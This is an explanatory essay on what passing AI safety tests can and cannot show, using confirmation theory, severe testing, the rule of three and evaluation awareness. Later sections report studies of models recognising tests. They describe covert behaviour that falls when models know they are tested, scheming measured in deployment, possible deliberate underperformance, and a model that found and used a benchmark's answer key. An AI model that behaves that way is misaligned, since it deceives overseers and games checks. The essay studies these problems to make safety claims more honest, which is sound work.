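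BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, seems partly to measure reasoning ability. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so some claims of low bias may partly reflect good reasoning.

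They don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Harm depends on the user, the task and the setting, and two sound benchmarks might cover different parts of it. They did not adjust for general ability, which could raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Either way, a word like "safety" or "bias" covers several measurements. The school's ranking of two assistants holds for these 520 prompts and these graders, but another refusal test might well reverse it.

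### Who decides what is adequate

Even with a valid test, someone has to choose the standard. Lee and colleagues give templates for wording several kinds of safety claim. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, and a marginal claim compares it with another system. They have a separate template for thresholds, where the main claim is that a system meets defined limits for deployment in a given context. The table applies these wordings to version 2.1.

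| Kind of claim | Model wording | For the invented assistant | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments" | Version 2.1 is acceptably safe for answering staff questions in English | Who accepted the remaining risk |
| Marginal | "at least as safe as the previous deployed version" | Version 2.1 is at least as safe as version 2.0 on the 520 prompts | Whether version 2.0 was safe |
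| Threshold | "meets defined safety thresholds" | Version 2.1 gives harmful replies to fewer than 1 in 100 requests of the kind tested | Who chose 1 in 100, and why |

An absolute claim in this sense still allows for some risk, because of the word "acceptably". A writer who makes a marginal claim doesn't have to state how much risk is acceptable, but relies on the older system as the standard. If version 2.0 was released because it was no worse than 1.9, and 1.9 because it was no worse than 1.8, nobody may ever have asked whether the first version was safe. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims frequently relied on a baseline system without establishing how well it had been assured.

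Their own case study shows how much the result of a check depends on the chosen limit. In a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. No correct scores existed, so the researchers measured how consistent the two reviewers were on 200 synthetic bids. Pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one person and the AI 2.8%. The researchers also checked the new rate against an acceptance limit of 5%, which a process noticeably less consistent than the old one could have met. Two reviewers can also agree on an unfair score, so consistency alone is weak evidence that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old.

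In another of their examples, an organisation sets its risk threshold at 0.25, estimates a system's risk score at 0.18 and finds the system acceptable for deployment. With a threshold of 0.15, the same system would have failed. Calling a system "adequate" or "acceptable" gives the result of the comparison but not the standard or who set it. AI developers often set the standard, run the test and announce the result themselves. Anthropic, for instance, set its own CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. The people who would suffer from a wrong decision, such as a hospital's patients, may have had no say in the standard. In some cases a law sets it instead.

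The developer may know the system best and so be well placed to set the validation criteria, but it matters whether they were set before the results came in. Rykiel allows validation criteria to change as a model develops, which makes sense for a scientist who is still learning what the model can do. A developer with a release date could use the same freedom to weaken the criteria. Meeting a list of criteria may not be enough to show that a model is adequate, either. Parker describes a study of water policy in the Rhine delta whose evaluators answered yes to a series of questions about their model and declared it adequate, without explaining why those answers were together enough.

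A developer can put the standard and its source into the claim:

> The developer judges version 2.1 adequate for answering staff questions in English with its filters on. Before testing, the developer set a limit of 1 harmful reply per 100 requests of the kind tested.

Staff who think that 1 in 100 is too many can then argue about the number.

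## What passing tests confirms and what it leaves open

Oreskes and colleagues called a model "confirmed" when observations partially supported it. The word means much more when a hotel confirms a booking, because the guest can now count on the room. A headline such as "Tests confirm assistant is safe" could have either meaning.

### Two meanings of "confirmed"

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two senses of "confirm". In the first, which he called firmness, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis is probable given that evidence, usually more probable than not. In the second, which he called increase in firmness, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than before.

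The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the difference with a rare disease. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, and a test detects 99% of cases but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 2%. The result confirms the disease in the second sense, since the disease is now nearly 20 times as probable. But it doesn't establish that the patient has the disease, because the patient is still about 98% likely to be healthy.

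Passing a safety test usually confirms a safety claim in this weaker sense, because a safe system is more likely to pass than an unsafe one. Evidence can also support several incompatible hypotheses at once. When antibiotics fail to cure an infection, every viral diagnosis becomes more probable, even if the patient has only one virus. Similarly, the invented developer's 520 clean replies give some support to each of the inability, control and trustworthiness arguments.

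A result can raise the probability of a hypothesis only if the opposite result would have lowered it. The encyclopedia describes a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as confirming the father's guilt, and would have taken a denial as confirming it too. A developer makes the same mistake by citing harmless replies as evidence that a model is safe if they would have dismissed any harmful reply as the product of an unrealistic prompt.

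### How far a clean result moves the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. To use it, a reader first expresses belief as odds, so that a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 75% is odds of 3. Bayes's theorem then gives a short rule:

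odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

In the July 2026 preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur applies this rule to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. One of Kaur's main cases is a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench.

Suppose a hospital's buyer thinks the invented assistant gives harmful replies to either 1 in 1,000 requests of the kind tested or 1 in 2,000, and finds the two rates equally probable. At 1 in 1,000, each reply has a probability of 0.999 of being harmless, so all 520 are harmless with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. At 1 in 2,000 the same calculation gives 77.1%. The buyer can now update:

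- likelihood ratio = 0.594 ÷ 0.771 = 0.77
- odds of the higher rate = 1 × 0.77 = 0.77
- probability of the higher rate = 0.77 ÷ (1 + 0.77) = about 43.5%

The buyer started at 50%, so the test has made little difference. Even the worse assistant would pass more often than not.

The same result is far more informative about higher rates of harmful replies. An assistant with a rate of 1 in 100 would pass only 0.54% of the time, compared with 7.4% for one with a rate of 1 in 200. The likelihood ratio is 0.073, so if the two rates were equally likely before the test, the probability that the assistant is the worse one falls to about 7%. Seeing no harmful replies is surprising at 1 in 100, where testers would expect about five, but not at 1 in 1,000, where they would expect an average of about 0.5.

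Comparing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate of zero doesn't change much either. An assistant that never fails would pass every time, so the likelihood ratio for 1 in 1,000 against zero is 0.594. If the two rates start out equally likely, the clean result lowers the probability of the 1 in 1,000 rate from 50% to 37%. No hypothesis can give the clean result a probability above 1, so 520 clean replies can't be stronger evidence against that rate.

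The conclusion also depends on what the reader believed before the test. A buyer who was 95% sure that the rate was 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 would still be 58% sure after the clean test. The result has confirmed the lower rate by making it much more probable, but the buyer still thinks the higher rate is more likely.

### One failure and any number of passes

No number of harmless replies proves that version 2.1 can't produce harmful output, but one harmful reply proves that it can, provided that the reply was really harmful and came from that version. Testers can guard against mistakes by reproducing the failure. Kaur calculates that if a procedure has probability ε of falsely reporting a reproduced failure, such a report multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the harm by 1/ε. If ε is 1%, the report raises the odds a hundredfold.

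Passing a test can't prove that something never happens, because any test can miss a rare enough failure. An assistant that fails once in a million requests would pass the 520 prompts 99.95% of the time. Even if the developer ran a million prompts, an assistant that fails once in a billion requests would pass 99.9% of the time.

A single failure shows that harm is possible, but not that it is common. If the assistant had given one harmful reply in 520, the claim "it never happens" would be false, yet the result would favour a harm rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by nearly seven to one, because the higher rate would usually produce more failures. This complicates Kaur's claim that at a harm rate of 1% a clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is correct, but at that rate both results favour the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. With 520 prompts and one rate double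 the other, a clean result outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

Claiming that a system lacks a capability means claiming that nothing anyone tries will bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations therefore set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a system can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the system badly, and there is no principled way to tell whether they got its best performance.

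One example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. In the first published results, the model exploited 5% of them. Another project then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around it), and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Taking 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

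Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse, because testers then need to find only what human attackers could find. Testers may also have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, though they would lose much of this advantage if someone stole or published the model's weights. A system acting on its own is a harder problem, because it might use abilities that no tester discovered, or perform badly on purpose if it recognises a test.

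### When "not falsified" is worth saying

The philosopher Karl Popper thought scientists should ask of a hypothesis "what tests, what trials, it has withstood", rather than how probable it is. He called a hypothesis corroborated if it had withstood serious tests. "Not falsified" is a much weaker description, because it also fits a hypothesis that nobody has tested. For example, the developer could ask the assistant 520 questions about growing tomatoes and truthfully report that nobody has falsified the claim that the assistant never produces harmful output.

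In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo turned Popper's idea into a requirement. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have revealed the claim's flaws, had there been any. Mayo calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method had little or no chance of revealing such flaws.

One of Mayo's examples is a set of clinical trials at Duke University, run between 2007 and 2010. More than 100 patients signed up for cancer treatment that a prediction model would tailor to their tumours. Developers should check such a model on samples they have held back. According to a student who raised the alarm, the researchers removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When a team at another cancer centre kept the held-back samples separate, the model predicted no better than chance. The model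 had passed its original check, but almost any model would pass a check run that way.

Mayo also distinguishes "poorly tested" from "improbable". Physicists had long thought the Higgs particle probably existed when they tested the claim well, in about 2012. Similarly, an AI developer may have good general reasons to expect a new version to be safe, such as a long record with similar versions. Those reasons may make the safety claim probable, but they don't make a weak test of the new version stronger.

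*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* gives a formula for severity when a hypothesis passes. It is the probability, if a particular alternative were true, of a result less favourable to the hypothesis than the one observed. Since the developer observed zero harmful replies, any harmful reply would have been less favourable. For an alternative failure rate p, the formula becomes

severity = 1 − (1 − p)⁵²⁰

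The same clean test is therefore severe for some claims and feeble for others:

| Claim about requests of the kind tested | Chance that an assistant exactly at the limit passes | Severity of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to fewer than 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmful replies to fewer than 6 in 1,000 | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| Harmful replies to fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| Harmful replies to fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 5.1% |

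Likelihood ratios can hide this difference. Mayo (2025) points out in *Severe Testing* that a claim can do far better than its rival and still be poorly tested. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, and so favours the hypothesis that 90% are white, but it barely tests 90% against 80% or 30%. Likewise, the clean result favours a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by almost fourteen to one, but it doesn't show that the rate is 1 in 200, because lower rates fit the result even better.

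Mayo also objects to selective reporting. Suppose the developer writes ten sets of 520 prompts, tries them all and publishes only a clean one. If the true rate is 1 in 200, a single set has a 7.4% chance of coming out clean, but the chance that at least one of the ten will is about 54%. A reader who thinks the published set was the only one will calculate the same likelihood ratio as before and be badly misled.

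Under the likelihood principle, which many Bayesian statisticians accept, the likelihoods contain all the evidence once the data are in, so the severity of the procedure has no separate bearing on the evidence. These statisticians can reply that the reader should use the data from all ten sets. That is a good answer for anyone who has the data, but usually only the developer does. Whichever school of statistics is right, a reader of a system card needs to know how the developer chose the published test.

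### The rule of three

The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that a result leaves plausible at a stated confidence level. After a clean test, the 95% bound is the rate at which severity reaches exactly 95%. For 520 prompts, solving (1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.574%, or about 1 in 174. An assistant with a higher failure rate would give at least one harmful reply in more than 95% of such tests. The invented safety claim rounds this bound up to get its limit of 6 in 1,000.

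The rule of three is a shortcut to nearly the same answer. After n trials without an event, the 95% bound is about 3/n, which is 0.577% for 520 prompts. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The rule is usually credited to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who set it out in the 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* But *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, traces discussion of the rule in medical journals to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown.

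*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule when some were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 50 patients can claim only that the death rate is below about 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, about any report of zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. A reader of the invented evaluation should ask how thoroughly its graders looked, because they may have missed some harmful replies.

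The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. A planner who expects a million requests and multiplies by 0.574% gets 5,740 harmful replies, even though the true number could be five. A new product with 52 clean tests has a bound of about 5.6%, so reading the bound as an estimate also makes that product look ten times as dangerous as the assistant, only because its developer has tested it less.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later calculations. It recommends starting from all the available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty. This is sound advice for a planner, but in a public safety claim the starting beliefs would often come from the developer, who has an interest in the answer. A developer can publish both the bound and the estimate, as long as readers can tell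 which is which.

### What a clean test lets a developer claim

Kaur arranges the possible claims in a "ladder" and gives the number of clean replies each requires, which depends on the harm rate the developer wants to exclude. For claims about a shift in the odds, Kaur compares that harm rate with half that rate. The figures below follow from the formulas already given.

| Claim after a test with no harmful replies | Concern is 1 in 100 | Concern is 1 in 1,000 | Concern is 1 in 10,000 |
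|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a calculated 95% bound | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds have shifted towards the lower rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A system at the rate of concern would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds have shifted by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have shifted by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

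With 520 prompts, the hypothetical developer can make every claim in the first column except the last, but can report only the bound in the other two columns. For a concern of 1 in 100,000, even the twofold shift requires 138,629 clean replies, more than the 100,000 that Kaur treats as the largest feasible test.

The size of the shift needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe system as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If this regulator starts from even odds, they should want a hundredfold shift, so 520 clean replies are too few in every column.

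Readers may mistake the ladder's column headings for the system's actual harm rate. Kaur writes that a laboratory using AdvBench on a category of harm "with a one percent base rate" may claim a tenfold shift towards safety. The 1% here is the rate that the developer has chosen to worry about, since a system that failed 1% of the time would almost never produce the clean result. A developer who chose 1% only because the test was small would be fitting the concern to the evidence, so the column should be chosen by how serious the harm is.

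The calculations support the view that benchmarks of a few hundred prompts can provide considerable evidence about common harms but almost none about rare, catastrophic ones. This supports only part of Kaur's broader case against critics who treat safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. Comparing two systems takes more data. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%.

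#### Would the test have caught it?

All these calculations hold only if an unsafe system would fail this test at the stated rate. Testers can check this with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability or behaviour in question. If the test finds nothing in the control, a clean result for a new model means very little. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

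The same gap can weaken research on AI. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) tests whether the format of a written theory affects the program a language model builds from it. The results did not support the main hypothesis. The researchers ruled out two measurement faults that might have hidden an effect, but they acknowledged that they had not run a positive control, so we don't know how small an effect their method could have detected.

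Testers also need to know how often their method succeeds against an acceptably safe system, because a high success rate against unsafe systems doesn't by itself show that the test can distinguish the two. In an invented example from Kaur, a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds shift towards safety by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to shift the odds as far from a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 towards one of 1 in 2,000. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

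Positive controls partly answer Barnett and Thiergart. A team that regularly brings out a capability in a control model has some reason to think it would have found the same capability in the new model, provided the two are similar enough. A team that can bring out hacking skills in a cooperative model may miss them in one that behaves differently under test. Kaur also accepts that a clean benchmark, however large, provides almost no evidence that a system couldn't produce a harmful output under any method. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right about the claim "it lacks the capability", but tests can still put an upper limit on the rate of harm under a stated method and conditions.

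#### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

The formulas treat each prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few. If the assistant refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of rewordings and ρ measures how similar the results are within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

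Suppose the developer wrote 52 families of ten prompts and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 1.9, so the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur treats 274 as a rough guide and advises against putting it into the formula for the exact bound. A beta-binomial model, which represents the families directly, raises the 95% bound from 0.57% to about 0.8%. If ρ were 1, the developer would have the equivalent of only 52 trials, and the bound would be 5.6%.

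Repeated answers need the same care. In Kaur's account of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among them. Users would want that number because they receive individual responses. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one attack campaign rather than a hundred separate trials.

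#### Kaur's own limits

Even 520 independent prompts may not resemble what users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, and a test of harmful requests should differ from those, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attackers' requests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests.

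Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and doesn't claim it is new. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers have published few estimates, and the success rates of an attack method against safe and unsafe systems are hard to measure. Adaptive attacks might also find rare harms with fewer trials than the theory allows, which would change its conclusions about what is feasible. The arithmetic in the ladder is the most secure part of the work because it doesn't depend on any survey of real systems. Placing a particular harm in the column for 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 still requires judgment.

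### Four phrases for the same result

A developer could describe the 520 clean replies with any of four familiar phrases. These phrases leave very different impressions, and most can't be judged without a rate.

| Phrase | What makes it true | For the 520 clean replies |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of harmful output" | Nobody has found any, however little they looked | True, though it would also be true without a test |
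| "Evidence of absence" | The result is more probable if harm is absent or rare than if it is common | Strong against a rate of 1 in 100, weak against 1 in 1,000 |
| "Cannot rule out harmful output" | The result would be reasonably probable even if the harm occurred | True for a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| "Ruled out harmful output" | The result would be very improbable if the harm occurred | True for 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, never true for all rates above zero |

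Whether "no evidence" amounts to "evidence of absence" depends on how thoroughly someone has looked. *Missing data as data* uses the example of burglaries in a city. If 10% of residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, there may still be many burglaries among the rest. If 99% answer truthfully and none reports one, burglary must at least be rare. An official could report "no evidence of burglary" in both cases, so readers can't tell from that phrase how thorough the survey was.

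"No evidence of harmful output" and "cannot rule out harmful output" can both be true of the same result, as they are for the invented evaluation at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A developer who wants to reassure the public will prefer the first phrase, and a critic will prefer the second. Both can be honest, but readers won't learn from either phrase how thorough the testing was.

Some researchers prefer the phrase "not established". *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes standards for claims about how AI models explain themselves, and uses the phrase when a test finds no sign that a model's explanation draws on a particular cue. The test covered one intervention at one place in the model and one strength, so the model might still use the cue in some other way. The phrase does not overstate what a failed search for a capability shows. A developer who has tested thoroughly may find it too modest,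 since it applies equally to a test of five prompts and one of 50,000.

"Cannot rule out" has the same weakness. A developer cannot rule out harmful output whether they have run no tests or a million. To distinguish the two cases, a reader needs to know what rates of harmful output each developer can rule out. A developer with a million independent clean replies can rule out rates above about 3 in a million, while one who has run no tests cannot rule out any rate.

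## When a system behaves differently under test

A larger test can't make up for prompts that differ from users' requests, or for a model that treats testers differently from users. For example, if the invented developer's 520 prompts are all single messages, the developer would learn nothing about users' long conversations even by running 52,000 single-message prompts.

Small differences in how a prompt is worded can change a test result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) report in *The Evaluation Differential* that scores on AISI's scale differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. A developer who tested only one kind of prompt could be badly wrong about the other without making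 any statistical mistake.

The sycophancy gap can arise even when the model does not notice that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's stated or internal recognition that it is being tested, can create a further problem, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. The "evaluation gap" that Bengio and colleagues describe includes both problems.

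### Three ways to measure recognition

The simplest method is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) does this with tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research, while a second model plays the users and simulates the computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it reasoned before answering, mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but that result means little because AISI had no access to its reasoning.

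In July 2026 Anthropic published AISI's results for Claude Opus 5 in the model's system card. Opus 5 said it might be in a test 9.8% of the time. AISI attributes this low rate mainly to more realistic test environments. In its own tests, Anthropic had found significantly more stated awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It later found less in Opus 5 than in the models it used for comparison, and wrote that it was "unclear why".

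A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to look for this unstated recognition in a model's activations. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation accurately.

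These descriptions showed signs of recognition 16% of the time in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never said it suspected a test. The figure was 26% of problems on the popular coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 Anthropic evaluations.

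The low rate in real conversations suggests that the method doesn't find suspicion everywhere. But individual descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic caught some that included invented details. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives per-turn figures for Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Only the internal evidence indicated that the model recognised a test in 6.5% of turns, only the model's words did in 0.8%, and both did in 0.3%. Internal evidence therefore reveals many cases that counting mentions misses, but it gave no clear sign in most of the turns where the model mentioned a test.

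Researchers can also ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers scored higher than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how well the models would recognise tests unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

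"Low evaluation awareness" could refer to any of several measurements. Opus 5 mentioned a test in 9.8% of AISI's cases, but when AISI showed it real transcripts paired with imitations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 95% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

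### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines a safety claim only if the model acts on it. Some of the most direct evidence on this comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, training reduced the rate at which models acted covertly in tests but also made them more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they introduced it. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the improvement depended at least partly on the models recognising the test, so it might shrink in deployment.

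Other studies have found weaker effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning a difference in how often they complied with requests depending on the context they inferred. It also cites a finding that models' statements about being in a test have a limited effect on what they do. These results show that recognising a test is, on its own, poor evidence of a change in behaviour. They don't contradict the OpenAI and Apollo experiment, since models and tests differ.

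When a system's behaviour changes under test, its score can be too high or too low. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that some questions came from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found the answer key and used it, so its score on those questions reflected more than its research skill. Li and colleagues add that a model might behave worse in a simulation than in real use, because it detects that its simulated actions have no consequences.

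A developer therefore can't correct a result just by knowing how often the model recognised the test. Suppose the invented assistant showed internal signs of recognition on 16% of the 520 prompts, or about 83. The developer could discard those replies and calculate a new upper confidence bound from the other 437, which would be about 0.7%, slightly higher than the original 0.57%. But the new bound is reliable only if the method caught every case of recognition and the discarded prompts were no more likely than the rest to draw a harmful reply. The second condition may not hold, because the most blatant requests for harm are probably also the easiest to recognise as tests.

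### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest comparing behaviour directly. For any one behaviour, they define the Evaluation Differential as

rate under test − rate in deployment

The model, tasks and scoring must be the same in testing and in deployment. If the behaviour is harmful, a negative difference means that it is more common in deployment. The calculation does not depend on the cause, so a difference due to the phrasing of prompts counts as much as one due to the model recognising the test.

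An average score can't show this difference. Suppose testers run two assistants through equal numbers of test-like and realistic conversations. Assistant A gives harmful replies in none of the test-like conversations and 10% of the realistic ones, while assistant B does so in 5% of each. Both average 5%, although A's differential is −10 points and B's is zero. Running more conversations would only make the averages more precise. A benchmark of only test-like conversations would be even more misleading, because A would score 0% to B's 5% and look safer.

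What a writer can still claim depends on the differential and on the kind of claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four classes:

| Class | Typical claim | What the writer can still say |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The model can do this task, or its failure rate is below a limit measured in conditions harsher than use | The claim stands, provided that for a limit there is evidence that the conditions really were harsher |
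| Degraded | The model does this in 5% of cases | The test rate is some evidence about deployment, but not an estimate of the rate there |
| Inverted | The rate in deployment is below 10%, when other evidence puts it above | The claim holds for the test only |
| Undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the differential | The claim is weaker than it looks, and the writer should name the evidence that would settle it |

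Their worked example is an inverted claim. An evaluation finds scheming, the covert pursuit of goals, in 5% of cases, and the developer claims that the rate in deployment is no higher than 10%. Other evidence suggests that scheming is 20 points more common in deployment, so the differential is −20 points:

rate in deployment = 5% − (−20 points) = 25%

The test result was 5 points inside the limit, but the rate in deployment is 15 points over it.

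The 20 points are assumed for the example. Without that figure, a reader can still work out that the claim fails if the rate in deployment is more than 5 points higher than the rate under test. The reader can then consider whether a gap that large is plausible.

The invented developer has a much smaller margin, because the upper confidence bound is 0.574% and the limit in the claim is 0.6%. If harmful replies were even 0.03 percentage points more common in deployment than in the test, or three more in every 10,000 requests, the 520 clean replies would no longer support applying the claim to deployment.

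### Rewriting the claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this idea into an audit procedure called TRACE, short for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation. The auditor first writes the claim in measurable form, specifying the behaviour, any limit, the model version and the intended use. The auditor then builds conditions that resemble that use and checks whether people and models can tell them from the test. Next, the auditor runs the same tasks on the same version in both settings and calculates the differential. Removing possible giveaways one at a time shows which ones affect the result.

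Finally, the auditor publishes the original claim beside a restricted one. The first three rows below paraphrase Vishwarupe and colleagues' edits to claims from real evaluations, and the last applies the same edit to the invented assistant.

| Evaluation | Original claim | Restricted claim |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | The model is as good at web research as its score indicates | The model achieved this score under benchmark conditions, and its performance on users' own research is unknown |
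| Destructive-coding test | The model takes destructive actions no more often than a stated limit | The model stayed within the limit in the evaluation, and the claim about deployment is suspended until someone repeats the tasks in realistic conditions |
| OpenAI and Apollo's covert-behaviour tests | After training, the rate of covert behaviour is below a stated limit | Training reduced covert behaviour in these evaluations, partly through recognition of the test, and the result can't by itself establish a lasting reduction in deployment |
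| The 520 prompts | Version 2.1 rarely produces harmful output | Version 2.1 produced no harmful output in reply to 520 single-message test prompts, and nobody has measured how it behaves in longer conversations |

Vishwarupe and colleagues worked from published accounts and had to infer parts of the original claims. OpenAI and Apollo's report, for instance, gives no limit they could use. Nobody repeated these evaluations in realistic conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues say the most immediate priority is a full audit with a leading developer.

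### Finding something to compare the test with

The rate in deployment is usually unknown, and developers test largely because they don't know it before release. Monitoring after release provides some information, but it covers different tasks and uses different scoring, so subtracting the monitored rate from the test rate wouldn't give the differential. An auditor usually has to imitate deployment instead.

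Souly and colleagues tried to make such an imitation. They recorded AISI's use of the programming assistant Claude Code, had a language model summarise each task, and reran the tasks in a simulated environment. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing.

The models could still identify the sabotage tests, often because the situations were so sensitive. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable. Companies probably don't yet use models for many of these high-stakes tasks, so even a flawless simulation of one would look unusual. A convincing comparison is therefore hardest to build for some of the most serious harms.

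Their success with ordinary tasks was also less certain than it looked. Opus 5 scored 95% in July 2026 in a similar comparison, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72%. AISI had switched to questions that better drew out the models' ability to spot the imitation, and reported that this raised every model's score. The rise from 62% to 95% therefore can't be read as progress between models, and some of the earlier failures to spot the imitation may have resulted from how AISI asked.

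Transcripts of real use have problems too. Li and colleagues found that models rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, whichever model did the rating. Which model was in the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Replacing the last few messages with ones from the model under test didn't remove the effect. Public collections of transcripts are also unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

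Someone must also decide which deployment to imitate, since a hospital and a school will use the same assistant differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend trying several versions where uses vary. They also warn that if the developer alone chooses, the audit may only authorise what the developer was already prepared to do. They want independent auditors and organisations that use the model to be able to challenge that choice.

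Given these obstacles, many audits today would probably end in "undetermined". That is better than an invented number, but if most claims get the same label, readers can't tell a good test from a poor one. A developer can help readers by publishing the margin, meaning how much worse the system could behave in deployment than under test before the claim fails.

### When "in our evaluations" is an honest limit

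Some decisions depend only on how systems compare on the same test. Anthropic names the test it used for comparison when it calls Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". The ranking could still be wrong if one model recognises the audit more often than another and behaves better as a result.

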